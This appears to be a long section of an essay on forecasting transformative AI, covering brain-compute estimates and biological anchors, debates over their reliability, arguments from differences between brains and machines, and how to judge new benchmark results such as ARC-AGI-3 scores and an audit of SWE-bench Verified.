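Some of the priors above count doublings of compute but don't specify how much compute would be enough. Forecasters have long based their estimates of that amount on the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. They estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, convert that into the total computation needed to train a comparable machine, and project when someone could afford it.

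In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses an early attempt by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had forecast the hardware very well, but he made no allowance for the step from hardware to human-level AI. Today's AI systems get their abilities from training, which means running a system an enormous number of times, so a computer that can run a mind may be far too slow to train one.

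### From synapses to operations per second

Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts for the most careful estimate of the brain's computation, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He gives most weight to a method that counts the signals between nerve cells (neurons). The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. A neuron that fires sends an electrical spike to its synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second.

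A simple model of what one spike does to the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He checks this against the computation needed to model each neuron's "decision" to fire, and gets the same range from 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each of 10¹¹ neurons. Learning could add to the total, and he calls it a significant source of uncertainty, but he thinks various models of it fit within the range too.

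Carlsmith's best guess is near the middle of his main range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Estimates from other methods vary more widely. Moravec estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, performs 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does more than that, and recent neural networks that predict its output use far more computation. Scaling up from those networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

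These are all estimates of how much computation is enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river but not the fewest that would do. In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them, for about $100,000, matched his best guess in theory. He warned that this did not mean brain-like AI was close, because somebody would still have to create the software, and the computers would need enough memory and fast enough connections.

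### Treating a human lifetime as a training run

The simplest way to estimate the computation needed to train a mind from the computation needed to run one is to treat growing up as the training. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by age 32, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP by then.

AI companies passed that figure years ago. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, used about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP in training. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2×10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4 about 5×10²⁶. The table compares the training compute of the two later models with a lifetime of brain computation, calculated at both ends of Carlsmith's range and at the level he thinks the brain is unlikely to exceed.

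| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in a lifetime | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times a lifetime | 50,000 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times | 500 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | one fifth | 5 times |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

Grok 4's training used more than a human lifetime's worth of computation across the whole main range of estimates, yet neither it nor GPT-4 matched a human at everything. This is strong evidence against the claim that a lifetime's worth of computation produces human-level AI with current methods. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave this claim a 30% chance, and thought that if it was true, there was a 90% chance somebody would have such a system by late 2026. If nobody has one by then, the probability of the claim falls to about 4%.

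We can't tell from the missed date which step of the argument failed. The brain may compute more than Carlsmith thinks, or present algorithms may learn less from each operation than a brain does. A newborn's brain also has structure that evolution took a very long time to produce, and the calculation includes no compute for producing it. Or compute may never have been the main obstacle. Skeptics will favor this last explanation, while forecasters who expect fast progress will favor inefficient algorithms, because researchers keep improving them. We also learn little from the crossing about how much compute is really required. If 10²⁴ FLOP is too little, the right number could be ten times higher or a billion times higher.

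### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to cover that whole range in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She uses TAI, or transformative AI, to mean a model whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and when an AI project could afford it.

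The report has six biological anchors, which Epoch AI summarizes in detail. The lifetime anchor begins with the calculation above, but Cotra's central figure is 10²⁸ FLOP, about 10,000 times higher. She raised it partly because human technology is often much less efficient than its natural counterpart, and partly because a low figure would have made it quite likely that AlphaStar, which plays a video game, had already used enough computation to be transformative. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a tiny roundworm, and got 10⁴¹ FLOP.

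Between these are three anchors that treat the machine as a neural network and estimate how much data it needs. The network has to run on about as much computation as a brain, with a margin. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the report assumes a model ten times the size of the human brain in case artificial networks are less efficient. The amount of data depends on the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a small change made the model better or worse. The result is immediate for a model that labels photographs, but it might take months for one that learns to run research projects.

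A made-up example shows how much the horizon matters. Suppose a network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and needs feedback 10¹⁴ times. If each piece of feedback takes one second of experience, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If it takes a thousand seconds, training takes 10³³ FLOP, and if it takes a million seconds (about 12 days), 10³⁶. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long cases. Which case applies depends largely on whether long tasks can be broken into short ones. An AI that learns to write a good next sentence might be able to write an essay without ever training on whole essays.

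The sixth anchor assumes that the machine needs as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, and that its training resembles evolution. Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined 65% of the weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

She then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's economy. These projections gave about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

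In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Progress had been faster than she expected, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough.

### Does the brain limit the date at all?

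Yudkowsky thinks no such estimate can date AGI. In his dialogue, the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost nothing on the other two. Better hardware forecasts would not have helped him, because not knowing any one of the three is enough to make the date unreliable.

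Yudkowsky argues that engineers who understood intelligence could build a mind that uses less computation than the brain, so the brain isn't a lower limit. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel that a chip could do more efficiently one after another. He also doubts that the brain sets an upper limit. Having enough computation for a brain-sized network helps only if that kind of network can become generally intelligent, and he suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would level off not very far beyond GPT-3. He was suspicious of the 2050 date in Cotra's 2020 report because it fits Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away.

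Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the report. The report describes one expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time anyone can afford it, someone will plausibly have used it or found a cheaper way, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date. If researchers find a completely different method first, AI comes sooner and the limit still holds. In a separate essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with critics about most of the specific weaknesses they have raised.

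He was less impressed by Platt's Law. His own median was about 2060, and several people he knew had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years, so using the framework didn't commit anyone to a forecast of thirty years. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, arguing that it would look very good if AGI came in the following decades, at least compared with the usual view at the time that AGI was nowhere near.

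An upper limit is easier to defend than a forecast because it claims less. But if transformative AI will probably arrive before the method's median date of 2050, a reader should expect it earlier than 2050, and Karnofsky expected it a decade after 2050. He explains that he leans towards later dates because such a large claim carries a burden of proof. Cotra treated her curve as a rough central estimate, probably too early for the next few years and too late for the distant future. So people who agreed about the model used the same curve differently, as a limit, a best guess and a starting point for adjustments.

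Later events have favored Karnofsky on one point. Language models kept improving well past GPT-3 as companies made them larger. But companies also added new kinds of training, so nobody has tested the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky has done better on the date. Karnofsky took the dialogue to imply a median somewhere between 2025 and 2040, which is closer to most current forecasts than 2050 is.

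### One wrong growth rate

In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander examines why the date the report predicted now seems about twenty years too late. He concludes that most of its assumptions held up. Progress did come from bigger training runs, and spending and chip prices roughly followed Cotra's projections. The big error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but later data showed about 200%.

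Over ten years, improvement of 30% a year makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient, while 200% a year makes them 59,000 times as efficient. Alexander relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements. Those measurements show hardware for the largest training runs growing by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient each year, so *effective compute*, the product of the two, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Alexander gives Cotra's expected total as 3.6, but that is the measured figure for hardware alone. Her three trends multiply to only about 2.5, so the gap between her forecast and the measured growth was wider than he says.

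The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor at the two growth rates, starting from the about 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 used in 2020. This simple calculation leaves out the faster spending growth that Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she put on later progress.

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight | Reached at 2.5 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
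|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2065 | 2037 |

If we add up the weights from the top, the total passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, which gives 2049 at the slower rate and 2031 at the faster one. These dates are within a year of Cotra's 2050 and of the 2030 that Crox got by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's later version of the model. Changing only algorithmic progress in the simple calculation gives 2035.

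Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study, which found that reaching the same score on an image-recognition test took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative system that nobody has built. Later research suggested raising the rate instead, because algorithms improve slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster on the hardest ones.

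She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted, almost in passing, that the model's results depended heavily on it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. A wide range for the rate of algorithmic progress would have put much more probability on the years around 2030.

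One weakness of Alexander's verdict is that transformative AI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing Cotra's date with what people now expect, and Crox's 2030 counts as a success only because it matches those expectations. If progress stalls next year and AGI comes in 2052, the original forecast will look excellent and the corrected one mistaken. The finding about algorithms is much firmer than the finding about the date, because it rests on measured growth rates up to 2025.

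### Objections to the rescue

Some of Alexander's critics think he is too lenient toward the method. They point to *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. From 2024, companies got large gains by letting models reason for longer. By outside estimates, GPT-5's training used only a few times as much computation as GPT-4's, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecasting model that tracks training compute leaves out these gains, and the critics say this is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky warned about. Alexander accepts that progress sped up in 2024, but he considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm or to explain a twenty-year error. Defenders of the report add that extending reasoning further soon becomes expensive.

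The critics also object to the averaging. Alexander notes that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if we keep only the plausible ones in the middle. He isn't sure whether that was good design or luck. The critics think giving roundworms a tenth of the weight disconnects the method from its subject, even if the errors cancel. That is a fair reason to trust the method less, since its next errors may not cancel. But the averaging barely affects this forecast, because the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date.

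Another suspicion is that Cotra chose the date first, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another input until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replies that hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. That explains why she started from 68%, but not why she chose to lower it. Nobody can test this suspicion about Cotra, but readers can ask any forecaster with this many adjustable inputs which ones they changed after seeing the first result.

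David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's review, found a more basic problem. Cotra's model includes an estimate of how much worse the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain. According to Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, she put this at roughly 300 times, give or take a factor of ten. She based it on comparisons between nature and technology, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. He points out that most of these have little to do with AI algorithms in 2020, so someone making the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would have got about the same answer.

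That makes it hard to say from which year to count algorithmic progress. Suppose the factor of 300 describes the algorithms of 2010. By 2020 they would have improved for ten years, which the model leaves out. At 30% a year, this improvement is a factor of 14 and hardly matters. At 200% a year, it is a factor of 59,000, which moves the date about four and a half years earlier when effective compute grows 10.7 times a year. If the factor describes the algorithms of 2030, the date moves later by the same amount. So correcting the rate of algorithmic progress, as Alexander does, makes this flaw more serious. Alexander asked his readers whether everyone had missed this point.

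### How much weight to give it

Brain comparisons are most useful against the claim that computers are far too weak for human-level AI. By Carlsmith's best guess, running a brain would take only a few chips. Grok 4's training used more computation than a brain does in a lifetime, even at the top of his main range. A skeptic can still argue that the software or data is missing, or that neural networks are the wrong approach. But a skeptic who blames a shortage of computing power needs to explain why Carlsmith's estimate is too low by a factor of thousands or more.

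The date this method gives for AGI depends much more on the assumed growth rate than on biology. The two ends of Carlsmith's range differ by a factor of 10,000, which is about ten years of progress at 2.5 times a year and about four at 10.7 times. The choice between these rates moves the medium-horizon anchor by 18 years. The faster rate may not last. If hardware for the largest training runs grew 3.6 times a year from 2026 to 2031, those runs would become about 600 times as large.

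Forecasters who still build models of this kind have largely stopped basing them on the brain. The AI Futures Project now uses METR's time horizons, which measure what AI systems can do, to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer needs. This replaces a guess about biology with a guess about which time horizon is long enough, but forecasters can test the second guess every few months as new AI models come out.

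Forecasters whose prior already reflects growth in compute should also avoid counting that growth twice, because the anchors add only a rough idea of how much computation transformative AI might need. With Cotra's weights, and treating each anchor as a fixed threshold, the table gives a 5% chance that this computation becomes affordable by the end of 2036 at the slower growth rate, and 80% at the faster one. Her own figure for 2036, in the 2020 report, was about 15%. If a forecaster starts at 25% for transformative AI by that date and gives the biological anchors a tenth of the total weight, the slower rate lowers the forecast to 23% and the faster one raises it to about 31%. A much larger weight would be hard to justify, because the anchors' forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate.

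## Using differences between brains and machines as evidence

People also argue from the brain without calculating anything. Fast-progress forecasters cite it as proof that a physical system can be intelligent, and skeptics cite things that brains do well and current AI systems do badly. Both sides usually have their facts right, but it is harder to work out what those facts imply about whether a particular event will happen by a particular date.

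### What the brain's existence proves

An average human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). Since the brain is a physical system, human-level intelligence can't break any law of physics, and it doesn't need much energy. If intelligence depends on the processing and not the material, a machine could be equally intelligent. This argument is an *existence proof*, in which one working example shows that something is possible. Many skeptics accept it. Williams's definition of responsible skepticism includes accepting that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do.

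An existence proof shows that something is possible, but not when people will achieve it. Birds had always shown that flight was possible, but nobody flew a powered aeroplane until 1903. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, but after some seventy years of trying, engineers still don't have a working fusion power station.

The brain's existence also doesn't show that current methods will succeed. The brain evolved, and no AI company builds its models that way. The brain would be the same whether larger language models were about to match it or matching it required a completely different design.

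The effect on a forecast is therefore small. Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with 10% of the weight on the possibility that AGI is impossible. A reader fully convinced by the existence proof can remove that 10% and rescale the rest, which raises the estimate to about 9%.

### How much people and models learn from

Skeptics often say that people learn from far fewer examples than machines. This is easiest to measure for language. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how small language models learn grammar, uses an estimate that an English-speaking child hears and reads about 100 million words by the age of 12. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, Yann LeCun says that a typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and he treats a token as roughly a word. By that count, the model gets 200,000 times as many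 words as the child.

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train good models on about as many words as a child encounters. The 2026 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), allows up to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. In the standard tracks, a model can go through its text ten times, so a model given 100 million words can process a billion in total, ten times as many as a child. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit computation.

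In 2025, the organizers ranked entries separately on language tasks and on resemblance to human learners. The winner on tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by guessing hidden words, and its designers changed which words they hid as training went on. Better training methods can therefore make up for some of the missing data, at least for the abilities the contest measures. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that these abilities are mainly syntactic. So even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can learn medicine or law from so little text.

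The child and the model in the 200,000-fold comparison also end up knowing different things. LeCun estimates that the model's 20 to 30 trillion tokens are nearly all the public text on the internet, which covers far more than any twelve-year-old has learned.

LeCun makes a different comparison, in bytes. At three bytes each, 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 115 terabytes.

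| Unit | Child | Language model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million by age 12 | About 20 trillion | The model, by a factor of 200,000 |
| Bytes | About 115 terabytes of vision by age four | 60 to 90 terabytes of text | The child, by a little |

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But if his comparison is right, children learn from a lot of data, and the argument about few examples is much weaker. A skeptic who uses both comparisons needs to explain how they fit together. The comparison in bytes also has weaknesses, since much of what a child sees is repetitive and children born blind grow up with normal intelligence. Companies train many models on images as well as text, so LeCun's conclusion could be true without applying to the systems people are forecasting.

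### Learning on the job and acting in the world

Another gap is that using a model doesn't change its internal connections, which companies normally fix before release. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, list this among the main differences between Claude and a human mind. A person remembers yesterday's conversation because it changed their brain, but a conversation leaves Claude's long-term connections unchanged. Developers can't simply keep training a model on whatever it encounters, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

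Experts who accept that this gap exists disagree about how long it will last. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continuous learning and memory among the unsolved problems. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, although in December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and reward, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. But Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* also reports that he considers forgetting "totally curable" with a method he and Javed developed. The two have founded a company to build systems that keep learning, so they have an interest in making this claim.

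LeCun's latest public argument is about the physical world. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that nobody has level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. One critic replied that self-driving cars already carry passengers and drive better than people.

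Gary Marcus and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, rely less on comparisons with living things. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it doesn't mean AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Karpathy said in October that advanced AI can finish in weeks work that could have taken experienced professionals years. In Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he attributes the disagreement about AI largely to how people use it. He says most professionals still see only a modest benefit, while a few see "the curve going vertical". If he is right, the gaps in learning haven't prevented large gains in some highly technical fields.

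### Evolution and aircraft

Another reply to LeCun was that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. Some also count evolution as *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. On this view, we should compare a child learning a new word with a trained model learning a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

The human genome limits how much evolution could have taught us in advance. It has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while a training set of 20 trillion tokens takes up 60,000 gigabytes. Evolution couldn't have passed on anything close to that much information, but it could have passed on a brain structure that learns quickly. A skeptic can say that AI researchers still have to find such a structure, though a fast-progress forecaster can answer that its description must be fairly short.

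Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that most differences between brains and machines are almost no evidence about AI timelines. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when simple, wasteful ones would serve human purposes. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth more dangerous, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer would be more likely to die before reproducing. Evolution therefore strongly favored efficient ways of learning that engineers may not need. Our brains would look the way they do even if a simple network ten times their size could match them.

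Kokotajlo compares this with flight. In the late nineteenth century, nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or steered without crashing, and a skeptic could have listed many other abilities that machines lacked. Aeroplanes did not need some of them, and engineers soon worked out the others. Kokotajlo's data show that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. So a skeptic who cites a gap between brains and machines has to show that AI needs to close it, and that researchers won't close it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training.

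A skeptic could object that Kokotajlo chose the analogy already knowing that aircraft worked, and could instead choose a natural ability that engineers have failed to match. This objection applies to his choice of flight but not to his choice of measure, because he guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key before he collected the data. He calls the case weak evidence and would like to see a study of other machines with biological counterparts to find out whether flight was typical.

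People draw opposite lessons from the history of flight. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* emphasizes that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and tested models of lift in wind tunnels, which suggests that AI researchers should study brains. Kokotajlo thinks this kind of insight determined who flew first, but engines determined the decade in which it happened.

Kokotajlo's version of the fast-progress argument is also hard to test. It implies that human-level AI should arrive within a few years of companies being able to train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime. On the central estimate in the previous section, the largest training runs passed a lifetime's computation in 2022. But Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, which means he could still say that the milestone is ahead. A fast-progress forecaster who uses the analogy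 as evidence should define the milestone and specify how many years "a few" means.

### Naming the task in advance

These arguments suggest that a claimed difference between brains and machines is evidence about a forecast only if the person claiming it says in advance which task AI will fail at because of it, and until when. A difference that isn't tied to a specific task would probably exist whether AGI was near or far.

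Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within ten years. They think there is a 90% chance that today's AI would have some striking gap if AGI is that close, and a 95% chance if it isn't. Learning of such a gap lowers their forecast from 30% to 29%. Now suppose a skeptic predicts that AI will still fail at a particular task in 2028, and the reader thinks failure has a 30% chance if AGI is close and a 90% chance if it isn't. Failure would lower the 30% forecast to about 13%, and success would raise it to 75%.

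In 1961, Mortimer Taube linked a difference between brains and machines to a task when he claimed that computers couldn't translate because they lacked intuition. He was wrong. Either translation doesn't need intuition or computers have something that does the same job, and a forecaster doesn't have to decide which.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" is harder to score as a prediction because it doesn't specify a task that language models can't do. Since 2021, critics have used it for language models that, in their view, recombine words by statistical pattern without understanding them. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, uses it to make fun of these critics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs, according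 to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Anyone who had concluded from the phrase that language models couldn't contribute to important new mathematics was wrong. People who used the phrase without drawing any such conclusion made no prediction that could turn out to be false.

The same is true of a claim by François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs tests of AI reasoning. He said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). To check this, we would need to know when AGI would have arrived otherwise.

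LeCun's claim about driving still holds. He names a difference, which is that machines understand the physical world poorly, and a task that no AI has managed. He also said in October that language models suit tasks with predictable sequences, including programming and mathematics (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). The Riemann proof fits his division between tasks, although AI had already produced impressive mathematics when he said this. His point would become a forecast if he added a date, for example by predicting that no level-5 car will be on sale before 2030.

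Even then, the gap would matter only for some forecasts. It should have little effect on forecasts of SAR, or of AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, since neither depends on mainly physical work. But someone who thinks robots will remain clumsy for a decade should give a later date for the harder Metaculus question, which requires a robot to assemble a model car.

The Riemann proof is an ambiguous test of the arguments about learning. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis even though it doesn't learn from its conversations. But Alpöge worked on the problem for months and could remember what had failed, so he may have supplied the learning that Claude couldn't. A skeptic could therefore predict that no AI will prove a result of similar importance before the end of 2028 unless a mathematician directs it from day to day.

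Kokotajlo sketches what he considers a good version of the argument about data. AI that transforms the world would have to run companies, lead armies and design new chips, where there is little experience to learn from and mistakes can do serious harm. If it learned slowly, its skills might be out of date by the time it acquired them. The skeptic would also have to show that larger networks won't learn efficiently enough and that researchers won't find a better method soon. Kokotajlo doubts some of these premises. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case that aeroplanes were too inefficient or too hard to control.

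Fast-progress forecasters can name tasks in advance too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that over the last three decades people named the Riemann hypothesis as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, he says, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. He says one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That explanation is less plausible when people chose the problem beforehand.

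### Brain-like structure in language models

Similarities between brains and machines, like differences, need to be tied to a named task before they count as evidence. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks and "aren't wired up like that at all". But Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a similarity between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the brain as described by *global workspace theory*, a leading theory of how the brain works. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read, and we can then talk about it and reason with it.

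The researchers looked for the part of the model's internal activity that it could express in words. They measured how a small change at each stage of processing affects the chance that the model will produce a given word, now or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand pieces of text, which separated the words the model was generally ready to produce from those it produced in one passage. The resulting patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any stage.

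The model uses these patterns for more than speech. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and it gave the franc as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When they suppressed the whole set of patterns, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a workspace.

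Claude resembles the brain only in part. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, whereas information in Claude only moves forward while it computes the next word. Claude can access any earlier point in a conversation, so in that respect its short-term memory is better than a person's. The patterns in Claude also correspond to words, while people can think in images and movements as well.

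This structure emerged during training without anyone designing it. That is evidence against the skeptical claim that engineers would have to understand the brain's workspace and build it in. It also supports Kokotajlo's point that machines can acquire a property of the brain before anyone knows how to give it to them.

Finding the workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. The model could do the same things before researchers looked inside it, and forecasts based on its test results already included those abilities. A reader who now expects AGI sooner should be able to name a task they expect AI to complete earlier. Gurnee and colleagues do make one prediction, that language models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Researchers can test this, but the result won't show when such a model could replace a human scientist.

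## Checking whether a new result is good evidence

If a forecaster names a task in advance, everyone knows what would count as evidence. A reader still has to check whether the AI did what the headline describes, because an accurate number can mislead when it measures something narrower than people assume. Before changing a forecast, it helps to ask how the testers ran the test, whether its questions were sound, whether its scale can still measure progress, who can confirm the result, and whether success carries over to useful work.

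### The harness and the settings

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

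ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so that score is the better one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The 99.9% score is more useful for judging what the whole system can do, and the next question is whether the same features help on other long tasks. A reader who saw the two scores a week apart could easily mistake the difference for progress.

Harnesses also make it harder to tell where progress comes from. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance in METR's time horizons probably came from code interpreters, checking tools and harnesses rather than from larger models. If he is right, the gains are poor evidence that scaling alone will lead to AGI. They can still support an early date for AGI, because companies will use whatever tools work.

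The settings behind companies' published comparisons need close checking. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and said the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Astra at a setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model.

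The missing tasks probably don't explain the lead. If Fable scored 50% on the 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would have added only 3.7 points. The cost figure is less reliable, since a model usually costs most at its maximum setting. A fairer comparison would also show Fable's cost and score at a lower setting.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real bugs in open-source software, using automatic tests to check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

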